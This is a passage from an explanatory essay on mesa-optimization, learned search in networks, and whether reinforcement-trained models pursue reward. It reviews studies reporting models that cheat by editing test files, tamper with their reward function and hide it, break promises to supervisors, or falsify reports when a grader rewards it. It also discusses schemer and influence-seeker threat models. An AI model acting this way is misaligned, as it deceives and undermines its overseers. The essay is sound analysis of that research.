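This proves that a layer can take a gradient step, but training might produce something else. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear layer on random regression problems, each with ten examples and ten input variables. On 10,000 test problems, it did as well as one gradient step. They also averaged its parameters with the hand-built ones, after correcting for scale, and the loss stayed the same. This is good evidence that the trained and hand-built layers compute their answers in the same way. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the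 Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later explained the match by proving that one linear layer can't do better than one gradient step on such data. Networks with several layers beat plain gradient descent and behaved like an improved version of it, but averaging the parameters of a five-layer network with the hand-built ones raised the loss.

The follow-up paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), came closer to language modelling. The networks learned to predict the next item in numerical sequences. Each sequence followed its own random rule, so the networks couldn't memorize the rules. The first layer learned to pair each item with the one before it, which gave later layers a set of examples to fit. Probes could read the coming item more accurately from deeper layers. As the sequence grew longer, the error of a seven-layer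 transformer fell almost exactly as predicted for seven steps of the proposed algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues called the learned algorithm a mesa-optimizer and the set-up a toy model.

### An objective that ends with the prompt

The mesa-objective in these experiments is

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sₜ₊₁ − Φsₜ‖²

Here sₜ is an item in the sequence, and Φ is a temporary rule for predicting each item from the last. The loss measures how badly the rule fits the items that have already appeared. Nothing outside the sequence affects the loss, and the network starts over with the next sequence. The argument about mesa-optimizers concerns goals that are about the world and persist from one situation to another. Minimizing prediction error over a prompt gives a network no reason to resist modification or deceive anyone.

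It is also doubtful that the attention layer represents its objective explicitly. Minimizing the sum of absolute misses on the line-fitting data gives a slope of 1.5 instead of 1.4. An engineer can make a general solver find that slope by changing its loss. The attention layer has no separate loss to change, because its parameters contain only a formula for a step on squared error, so it lacks what Flint calls retargetability. But if a programmer wrote the same formula into an ordinary program, most people would still say that the program runs gradient descent. "Mesa-optimizer" is a defensible name in this formal sense, as long as nobody infers the rest of the risk argument from it.

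The formal sense of optimization can be made much broader. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers as Optimizers*, studied networks that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. They describe each pass as a gradient step on an objective, which they define using the layers' own output as the target. With the simplest settings, the "gradient step" is whatever the layers would have computed anyway, so every such loop counts as optimization. The description helped them design better loops, but it can't be evidence that a network has a goal.

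### Do language models learn this way?

A proof that some transformer can run gradient descent doesn't show that a language model trained on ordinary text does. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argued this in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, using experiments on the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMa. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but the model's predictions changed when it was given the same eight labelled examples in ten different orders. This rules out ordinary batch gradient descent, though not every method that learns from one example at a time.

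They also pointed out that some matrices in the hand-built layer must be more than 99.99 percent zeros, while LLaMa's contain far fewer zeros. This objection is weaker because the 2022 paper had already noted that many different matrices can carry out the same step.

Later work suggests that transformers have several ways of learning from a prompt. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer networks on sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. When there were few rules to learn, the network identified the rule behind the sequence and recalled it. When there were many, it found earlier appearances of the current state and counted what came next. Gibson and colleagues traced both mechanisms by disabling connections one at a time, and neither is gradient descent. For larger language models, *When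 Context Sticks* (2026) cites a finding by Yin and Steinhardt that learning from a few examples depends mainly on attention heads that carry a compact representation of the task.

Behaviour alone won't show whether a trained network searches internally, because different algorithms can produce similar behaviour. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) found that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and a classifier that copies the labels of the most similar examples. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied prompts that contain earlier answers with their scores. Several language models shifted towards the kinds of answers that had scored well, much as they would under a reinforcement learning method, but the mathematical match is exact only under simplifying conditions. Other theoretical papers add further algorithms. *Transformers with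 Signatures* (2026), for example, constructs a transformer whose layers approximate the steps of Lasso, a form of regression that favours simple rules. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) uses a simplified network so that the algorithm stays easy to identify.

### MesaNet, a language model full of solvers

Engineers can build an optimizer into a network, which avoids the question of whether training produces one. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) replaces attention with a layer that solves a least-squares problem at each word or piece of a word. It finds the linear rule that best fits the keys and values so far, then applies that rule to the current query. The layer improves its solution over up to 30 rounds of conjugate gradient, a standard method.

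The largest MesaNet had a billion parameters and was trained on 50 billion tokens. It predicted text of the length used in training about as well as an ordinary transformer, but it scored 42 percent on tests of recalling information from the prompt, while the transformer scored 52 percent. Giving every solver fewer rounds made the model's predictions worse, especially late in a text, so the solver does contribute to them. Letting each solver stop when its answer was good enough preserved performance with about nine rounds on average.

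The 2019 paper defined mesa-optimizers as products of training, and MesaNet only partly fits that definition. Von Oswald and colleagues note that training discovers the objectives, by determining which keys and values each layer fits, but engineers supplied the optimizers. The model contains many explicit optimizers, each with an objective that an engineer can write down, and it is still a program that predicts text. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (Schlegel, Nasser and colleagues, 2026) has since turned MesaNet's update into a method for *training* networks, which works about as well as a leading optimizer. The same mathematics can therefore serve as a base optimizer or as a component of the trained model.

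### Looking ahead in chess

A chess network at least has to account for the consequences of actions. The engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network has 109 million parameters in 15 layers, processes a position once, and gives every legal move a probability. It still has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

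Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should matter before the knight has moved. The network keeps separate activations for each square, so the researchers could replace those for one square with activations from a slightly altered board.

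Across the puzzles, doing this in a middle layer to the square where the third move lands lowered the odds of the right first move enough to turn a 50 percent probability into 13 percent. Doing it to the most sensitive of the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square they had altered on the board, would have left the probability at about 37 percent. They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, disabling that connection would have cut a 50 percent probability to 18 percent or less. A probe identified the third move 92 percent of the time.

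These interventions are strong evidence that the network uses information about future moves, but they don't show that it compares different lines of play. The puzzles also weren't typical. In 83 percent of them, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers more than one line and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot with the position.

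The network may find a winning line and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer had the right move and the final output had a different one. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, but later layers shifted the output towards safer moves, and 87 percent of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the activations away from safety, the network solved 72 percent of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

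The network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97 percent of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose, so the network did not choose its move by this estimate. The argument about mesa-optimizers assumes that a network with a search will act on what the search finds. In this network, look-ahead is one influence among several, and learned habits can outweigh it.

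### Planning routes in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban-playing recurrent network, which carries its activations over from one moment to the next, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Its developers trained it by reward alone, without giving it a planning algorithm.

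Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, from the network's activations, which way the player and any box would later move at each square. The probes revealed whole routes before the player had taken a step. The network extended routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced some that didn't work. By writing a different route into the activations, the researchers could make the player follow it.

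*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) later explained parts of the mechanism in such a network. Some activations represent moving in a particular direction from a particular square, and some parameters extend a route from one square to the next. The strength of the activations works like a score that determines which branch survives and when the network backtracks. An earlier paper from the same group found that the network sometimes paces in circles on difficult levels, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a push.

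This is the best evidence so far of a learned search inside a network, since the network represents competing routes, does something like evaluating them, and chooses one. But it has only about 1.3 million parameters and plays one game. It also plans for each box separately, and each layer keeps its own scores. Researchers have found scores for routes, but no separate representation of the goal ("boxes on targets") that they could swap for another.

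### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models produce text one piece at a time, but they can prepare for a later word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" were present before the model began the second line.

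The researchers suppressed "rabbit", and the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and didn't rhyme. Across 25 poems, inserting a word this way worked about 70 percent of the time. The model had therefore prepared an ending and built the line to reach it. The researchers found more than one candidate ending, but they didn't find a step that scores "rabbit" against "habit".

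Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. In a simple case, a model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an", and the larger models had activations for the planned word that caused them to write "an". In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead.

### Search on the page

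Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and a search can be easy to see in them. For example, a model asked to make 26 from the numbers 3, 5 and 7 may write that 3 × 5 + 7 is 22, which is too low, that 5 × 7 − 3 is 32, which is too high, and that 3 × 7 + 5 is 26. The text contains several candidates, an evaluation of each and a choice, and the question gives the objective.

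Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used a game of this kind to train two small models, Qwen and Llama, by reinforcement learning. Qwen improved far more. Before this training, it already tended to check its work and go back after a mistake. Llama caught up when the researchers first trained it on examples of these habits. Examples with wrong final answers worked about as well as correct ones, which suggests that the habit of searching explains the improvement.

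A written search may still not be what produces the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed a model's answer. In those cases, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's 39 percent. Lanham and colleagues had earlier cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely from task to task. The written search is more likely to produce the answer in the number puzzle, because a model that can't find the solution in one step has to rely on what it has written.

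### Which parts researchers have found

The table applies the search definition to each case. "Not found" means the experiments described here didn't identify the part, though it could still exist.

| Case | Several candidates | Evaluation | Choice by that evaluation | Explicit objective | Did intervention confirm it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention trained on regression | No, it improves one answer | Only the direction of improvement | Yes, in the sense that each step follows it | Disputed; the formula is built into the parameters | Partly, by averaging parameters in one-layer networks |
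| MesaNet | No, it improves one answer | Yes, built in | Yes, built in | Yes, squared error | Yes, fewer solver rounds make predictions worse |
| Chess network | Some evidence | Not found within the look-ahead | Not shown, and habits can override look-ahead | Not found | Yes for future moves, not for a comparison |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes, in the strength of activations | Yes | Not found | Yes for routes; only part of the mechanism is understood |
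| Rhyming language model | Yes | Not found | Not shown | Not found | Yes for the planned word |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes, in the text | Often | Yes, usually in the prompt | Mixed; it depends on the task |

People specified the two clearest objectives. Engineers wrote MesaNet's squared error, and a user sets the target in a number puzzle, so neither is a hidden goal that training produced by accident. But researchers found future moves, routes and rhymes partly because they knew what to look for. They wouldn't know in advance what to probe for if the objective were unintended.

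## What a model trained on reward is aiming at

The reward itself is one unintended objective that researchers can name in advance. In reinforcement learning, a training program makes a network more likely to repeat whatever it did before it scored well, and textbooks often describe the result as an agent that maximizes reward. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this description confuses what the training program does with what the trained network pursues.

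### What a reward changes

Take a network with a single parameter θ that pulls one of two levers. It pulls the left one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so at θ = 0 both are equally likely. The left lever earns a reward of 1 and the right lever earns nothing. After each pull of the left lever, a simple training program adds this to θ:

step size × reward × (1 − p)

With a step size of 1, the first left pull adds 0.5 to θ and raises p to 0.62. The next adds 0.38 and raises p to 0.71. A right pull gives a reward of 0, so θ doesn't change. Eventually the network nearly always pulls left. The reward determined how far the program moved θ, but the network never received the reward as an input and contains nothing that represents it.

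Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds less like a prize. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the habits that led the robot to do so, such as spotting rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training hasn't strengthened any habit of seeking the button. A robot that pursues clean rooms also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons instead of cleaning.

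He calls something a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. This definition is about choices, so a network could meet it without an internal search or a stored objective.

Turner disputes the argument that training must favour networks that pursue reward because it selects for high reward. By the same reasoning, people would pursue genetic fitness, which they don't. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as rubbish reaching the bin. If the robot works in a blue room, Turner sees no more reason to expect early thoughts about reward than early thoughts about keeping the wall blue.

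*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this effect with the Price equation. Suppose a model writes ten answers to a question, five right and five wrong. Four of the right answers and one of the wrong ones begin by restating the question. Right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so each right answer is 0.5 above the average and each wrong one 0.5 below it. Answers that restate the question get a total push of 4 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, so restating becomes more common although nobody rewarded it. If no answer had restated the question, training could not have strengthened the habit. Whether training can produce reward-seeking therefore depends partly on whether the model ever reasons about reward.

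Some theorems guarantee that a learning program will learn the behaviour with the highest reward, but only under conditions that real training doesn't meet. Turner points out that a person who learned in the way the theorems require would end up crossing the world to take cocaine, and that an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

### Networks that follow the reward

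The writer Gwern Branwen replied with another version of the two-lever example. Suppose that after training, the reward moves from the left lever to the right one. The simple network keeps pulling the left lever. But suppose we train a network with a memory in the same way, switch the reward between the levers now and then during training, and show the network the rewards it has received so far. If the reward moves after training, this network pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and changes to the other one, even though its parameters are fixed.

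The training method was the same in both cases and contains no representation of a lever or a plan. Gwern concludes that even if a training method doesn't pursue reward, we can't infer that the networks it produces won't. The example is convincing on this point, but it doesn't show whether the second network would satisfy Turner's definition, because the network never has to choose between reward and some other result. We could also describe the network as looking for the lever that gives reward and using past rewards as evidence.

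Engineers build some other systems to pursue reward. The game-playing program AlphaZero is rewarded for winning and compares moves by their predicted results. In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes several answers, and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to *model-free policy gradient* methods, which adjust a network's choices directly, without using a model of their consequences. Gwern's example falls within that limit.

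One reader thought the title caused confusion by implying that there is only one optimization target. The reader proposed distinguishing the target of the learning algorithm from the target of the *policy*, the trained network's way of choosing actions. The algorithm adjusts the network to raise expected reward, so researchers who call reward its target are right, but the policy may or may not be optimizing for reward. This distinction doesn't settle Turner's separate claim that developers should think of a reward function as a schedule for building useful habits, not as a statement of how good each outcome is.

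### What Turner changed his mind about

Language models often cheat on their tasks, for example by writing the expected answers to a program's tests into its code. Many people took this as evidence against Turner. He has replied that the common term for such cheating, "reward hacking", covers two things. In *specification gaming*, a system finds an unintended way to produce something that scores well. In *reward optimization*, it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by rewriting the program that computes the score. Turner's essay was about reward optimization, and he thinks nearly all known cases are specification gaming.

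He now divides his position into three claims:

1. Reward is not by definition what a trained system pursues.
2. In realistic settings, reward functions don't represent goals.
3. Systems trained by reinforcement learning won't primarily pursue the reward signal.

Turner still holds all three, but with less confidence in the third. In 2022 he imagined a robot that knew nothing about reward until late in its training, when it would already care about other things. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has already read about reward, graders and AI systems that chase high scores, so it can reason about reward from the start. Training can then strengthen that reasoning if it leads to high scores. A model might also imitate the stereotype that smart AI systems want reward.

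As evidence on the third claim, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which, by his count, a model altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. The original paper, by Carson Denison and colleagues, reports 45 of 32,768, or about 0.14 percent, and in 7 of those 45 trials the model also edited tests that might have exposed the change. The model had first been trained on a series of tasks that rewarded milder kinds of gaming, and a version without that training never altered its reward function in 100,000 trials. The experiment therefore supports Turner's view that tampering is rare, but it also shows that training on other kinds of cheating can lead to some tampering.

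Turner predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a system into a reward optimizer. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a system choosing reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70 percent of the time, across varied tasks. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, without anyone having instructed it to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so. A second prediction concerns the cause of such behavior. Showing that the training was responsible, and not a stereotype of AI the model had read about, would take further evidence, such as the same result in a model that had never read about AI.

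### Opposite beliefs about the grader

A model that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what models believe about the grader. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as behaviour that depends on the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

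Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may treat the prompt as a test and give the answer the testers appear to want. The researchers instead trained each model further on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that presented the preference as a fact. The documents described what graders reward but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model couldn't simply copy the behaviour.

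Most of the preferences concerned programming style, such as whether to build a list in one line, with a *comprehension*, or step by step, with a loop. If the researchers taught a model only that the grader likes comprehensions, it might start using them because it inferred that users like them too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began to use them.

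The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader likes comprehensions and users like loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is

(rate of comprehensions when the grader likes them) − (rate when users like them)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 60 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points. A model that is unaffected by either preference has a gap of zero, and one that follows the users' preference instead has a negative gap. The researchers also ran the comparison with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law in place of users.

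They checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a different party (the grader, users or the leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did and the extra training was too weak to reverse this.

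### From early o3 to late o3

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average grader gap grew from the early version to the late one, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between other pairs of parties, such as users and the leadership, changed much less. This counts against the explanation that later versions were simply better at learning from the documents. The growth in the grader gap was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some longer ones.

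The researchers then tested honesty, a more serious matter than programming style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
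|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late version broke its promise about 87 percent of the time. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made it keep its word, even though the leadership now wanted the task finished. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator. An observer who saw only the 9 percent figure might have called the late version honest.

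Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with rewards for passing tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. The average grader gap rose from 33 points to 86 in the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in the one based on Kimi K2.5. These figures are for one feature, comprehensions, on short tasks. None of the documents mentioned editing test files, so the gpt-oss model had probably learned something broader than that trick.

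*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the main finding by applying the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. The effect may be absent in Olmo or too weak to detect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. Their evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run.

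### Which claim the experiments test

These results bear on Turner's third claim. They show that a model's behavior can depend heavily on what it believes the grader rewards, and that this dependence can grow during training. But they don't show that the model values reward for its own sake. It might follow the grader to avoid being modified, as the robot on the grid did, and the definition of reward-seeking deliberately includes both motives.

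The main tests also don't offer the choice in Turner's definition. A program works whether it uses comprehensions or loops, and the model that broke its promise did so to finish its task. The 87 percent figure is above Turner's threshold of 70 but measures something else, and nobody in the experiment tampered with a reward signal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, includes a case closer to Turner's definition. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, and a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model returned 4, giving up the task for the reward, though one selected example can't show how often this happens.

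These results strengthen the first claim. If models pursued reward by definition, the early version of o3 should have been as sensitive to the grader as the late one, and the two models that learned to edit test files should not have differed so much. The second claim, that reward functions don't represent goals, is about how to think of a reward function, so the size of a grader gap can't settle it.

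The distinction between pursuing reward and pursuing a grader's approval may matter less to someone deciding whether to trust a model than it does to Turner. A model that lies when it thinks the grader prefers lies is a problem whatever its final aim. The distinction matters more for predicting what the model will do when it could seize control of the grading, or when there is no grader.

### Other things a model could seek

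Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who take reward-seeking seriously should consider several similar goals. An action leads to a reward, the reward strengthens the tendencies behind the action, and those tendencies influence how the deployed model behaves. A model could aim at any step in this chain, so Redwood Research calls such models *fitness-seekers*, borrowing the word "fitness" from biology.

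One kind of model aims for a high reward for the whole *episode*, the set of actions that share a reward. Another aims for the highest *return* for its current action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow the action, with later ones usually counting for less. Language models often get a single reward at the end of the episode, and then the two kinds behave identically in training. They could differ later, because a model that aims only for the return for its current action has less reason to cooperate with its own future actions in a long plot. A third kind, the *influence-seeker*, aims to be the model that developers deploy, even if this means giving up reward.

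Redwood Research thinks these goals are plausible because each is simple and applies in every training task. A schemer needs an extra reasoning step, in which it recalls that it is performing well only to serve some long-term aim. Training never uses that step, so it may fade and leave a model whose only goal is to be selected. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it depends on how training affects unused reasoning. A model with only a collection of ordinary habits could also score as well as a model with any of these goals.

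The differences would matter in what Redwood Research calls an honest test. Developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training inside a sealed computer system and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that wants only reward on the current episode should accept if it believes the offer, even though its developers may then decide not to deploy it. An influence-seeker should decline because accepting could prevent its deployment. If developers respond by training against acceptance, they may end up with an influence-seeker, a schemer, or a reward-seeker that no longer believes such offers, so a better score on the test would be poor evidence of a safer model.

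It is also unclear what a reward-seeker would do outside training, where its actions may earn no reward. It might act as though it were still in training, or its other motives might take over. Redwood Research expects developers to influence which of these happens, for example by continuing to train models while people use them. But "get a high reward" has a definite meaning only where someone is giving rewards, so a model's behaviour while it is being graded may be weak evidence of what it would do if it controlled the grading process.

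### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

Developers usually train a model on varied tasks so that it won't rely on a trick that works in only one of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) describes a possible drawback. Its framework, *Trait Selection Decomposition*, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

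Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 practice problems. If they are all of one type, training has 10,000 chances to strengthen a habit suited to that type. If they are split evenly among 100 types, training has only 100 chances to strengthen each specialized habit, but it still has 10,000 chances to strengthen a strategy that works on every type. Working out what the grader rewards is such a strategy. Training can strengthen it only if the model sometimes tries it, and models trained on text about graders are more likely to do so.

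*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. In the model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to become dominant, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate. Turner described the mechanism in 2022, writing that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward through many tasks at once, but that it also selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities themselves.

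A model can also do well across many environments by working out what the user wants instead of what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards only what users want, training on varied environments favours neither strategy. Whenever the grader rewards something else, such as a program that passes its tests by cheating, the model that follows the grader scores higher. Developers can therefore weaken the pressure towards reward-seeking by fixing their graders, but only where they notice the mistakes.

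## Whether models fail like optimizers with a wrong goal

A model that follows its grader will tend to cheat in the same way whenever the grader rewards cheating, while a model without a steady aim might fail differently on every attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of failure is more common, and whether the balance changes as models grow and tasks get longer.

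### Splitting the error

The researchers gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The *bias* is the gap between the right answer and the model's average answer. The *variance* measures how much the answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

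A model that makes the same mistake every time scores 0. A score near 1 means almost all the error comes from variation between attempts.

Suppose three models each write a program 30 times, and two tests check every program. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the right result is always 1. The figures are invented.

| Model | Passes, test 1 | Passes, test 2 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
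|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

Model B's average result on each test is 0.5, which is 0.5 short of a pass, so its bias² is 0.25. Each result is also 0.5 away from that average, so the variance is 0.25 too. For pass-or-fail tests like these, error-incoherence is the chance that a model would pass on a second try if we picked one of its failures at random and let it retry that test. Model C would usually pass on a second try and Model A never would. Model C is also the best of the three, so high error-incoherence doesn't mean that a model is bad.

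The main models in the study were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions about science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and fixing problems in real software (SWE-bench). The researchers also asked about safety, for example whether a model would accept changes to its training objective. When they asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between the two answers on almost every attempt, though they chose this example because it was among the most variable.

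### Longer reasoning and larger models

Across these tasks, errors were more incoherent on questions where a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This doesn't follow just from models making more mistakes on harder tasks, though one reader called it obvious for that reason. A model can also fail a hard task in the same way every time, as Model A fails the first test.

The researchers also compared attempts at the same question, which keeps the difficulty fixed. Errors were much more incoherent in attempts longer than the median for that question than in shorter ones, although both groups were about equally accurate. This is the study's strongest evidence that length and inconsistency are correlated.

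It is weaker evidence that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Perhaps a model reasons for longer on attempts where it would keep switching between answers anyway. The researchers suggest that larger budgets also give models more chance to go back and correct mistakes.

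Averaging several attempts helped more. With o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, while the bias stayed the same. This works for exam questions, but an agent can't average its attempts once it has acted on one of them, for example by deleting a file.

The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, while error-incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the results were noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but the Llama 3 models did not become more incoherent on the hardest MMLU questions. The paper's summary emphasizes that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of the study, replies that coherence stayed the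 same or improved in most of the comparisons by size, and that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions.

Hägele and colleagues also cite an earlier survey, in which five people ranked 60 machines, animals, humans and institutions by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. But the second group was judging how well each entity's behaviour fits a single fixed goal, and capable entities often have many projects. One commenter thought Google is less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more.

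### A transformer trained to imitate an optimizer

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to build a simple mesa-optimizer. They used a bowl-shaped function of four variables, much steeper in some directions than in others. A hand-written program started from 20,000 random points and took small downhill steps of equal length. The researchers then trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step from its current position.

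To test a transformer, Hägele and colleagues put it at a new starting point and let it take 2,048 steps, each from where its last step had ended. They did this from 4,096 starting points and compared the final positions with the bottom of the bowl. As the transformers got larger, they finished closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

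According to the critique, the small transformers were biased because they lacked ability, not because they had the wrong aim. This seems right, since every path in the training data led to the bottom of the same bowl and left no rival goal for a transformer to learn. In the maze with red doors, by contrast, a program could become very good at seeking the wrong thing. The bowl experiment can show how quickly imitation improves, but not which of two goals a capable model would learn.

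"Variance" may also mean something different here. The transformers always chose their most likely next symbol, so a second run from the same point would follow the same path, and the variance must come from differences between starting points. Suppose a transformer starts equally often to the east and west of the bottom and always stops one unit short of it. Its average final position is at the bottom, so its bias is 0 and all its error counts as variance, although it makes the same mistake every time.

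### "Dynamical systems, not optimizers"

Hägele and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They first wrote in a blog post that language models "are dynamical systems, not optimizers". They later revised the post to describe the models as "natively" dynamical systems, and their paper limits the claim to language models "prior to reinforcement learning".

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule. Gradient descent is one. In the line-fitting example, each step replaces the slope m with 0.5m + 0.7, which brings it closer to 1.4. An optimizing system, as Flint defines it, is also a dynamical system, one that tends to move into a small set of target states. Calling a language model a dynamical system is therefore no reason to deny that it is an optimizer.

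The first wording rules out something that its own premise allows. The "natively" wording claims less, but it is hard to say what a transformer is natively, since before training it can't write English either. The paper's version is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. But developers had already used reinforcement learning on the reasoning models in the main experiments, so this version doesn't describe them. Whether it is true also depends on the definition of "optimizer", since von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers only to predict sequences, and the transformers learned to take steps much like those of gradient descent.

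The paper adds that systems that optimize a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Roughly, this means a system picked at random has no chance of being one of them, just as a random number between 1 and 2 has no chance of being exactly 1.4. The critique quotes a reply by Claude Opus 4.5, which points out that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic. Language models do both, because training doesn't pick systems at random.

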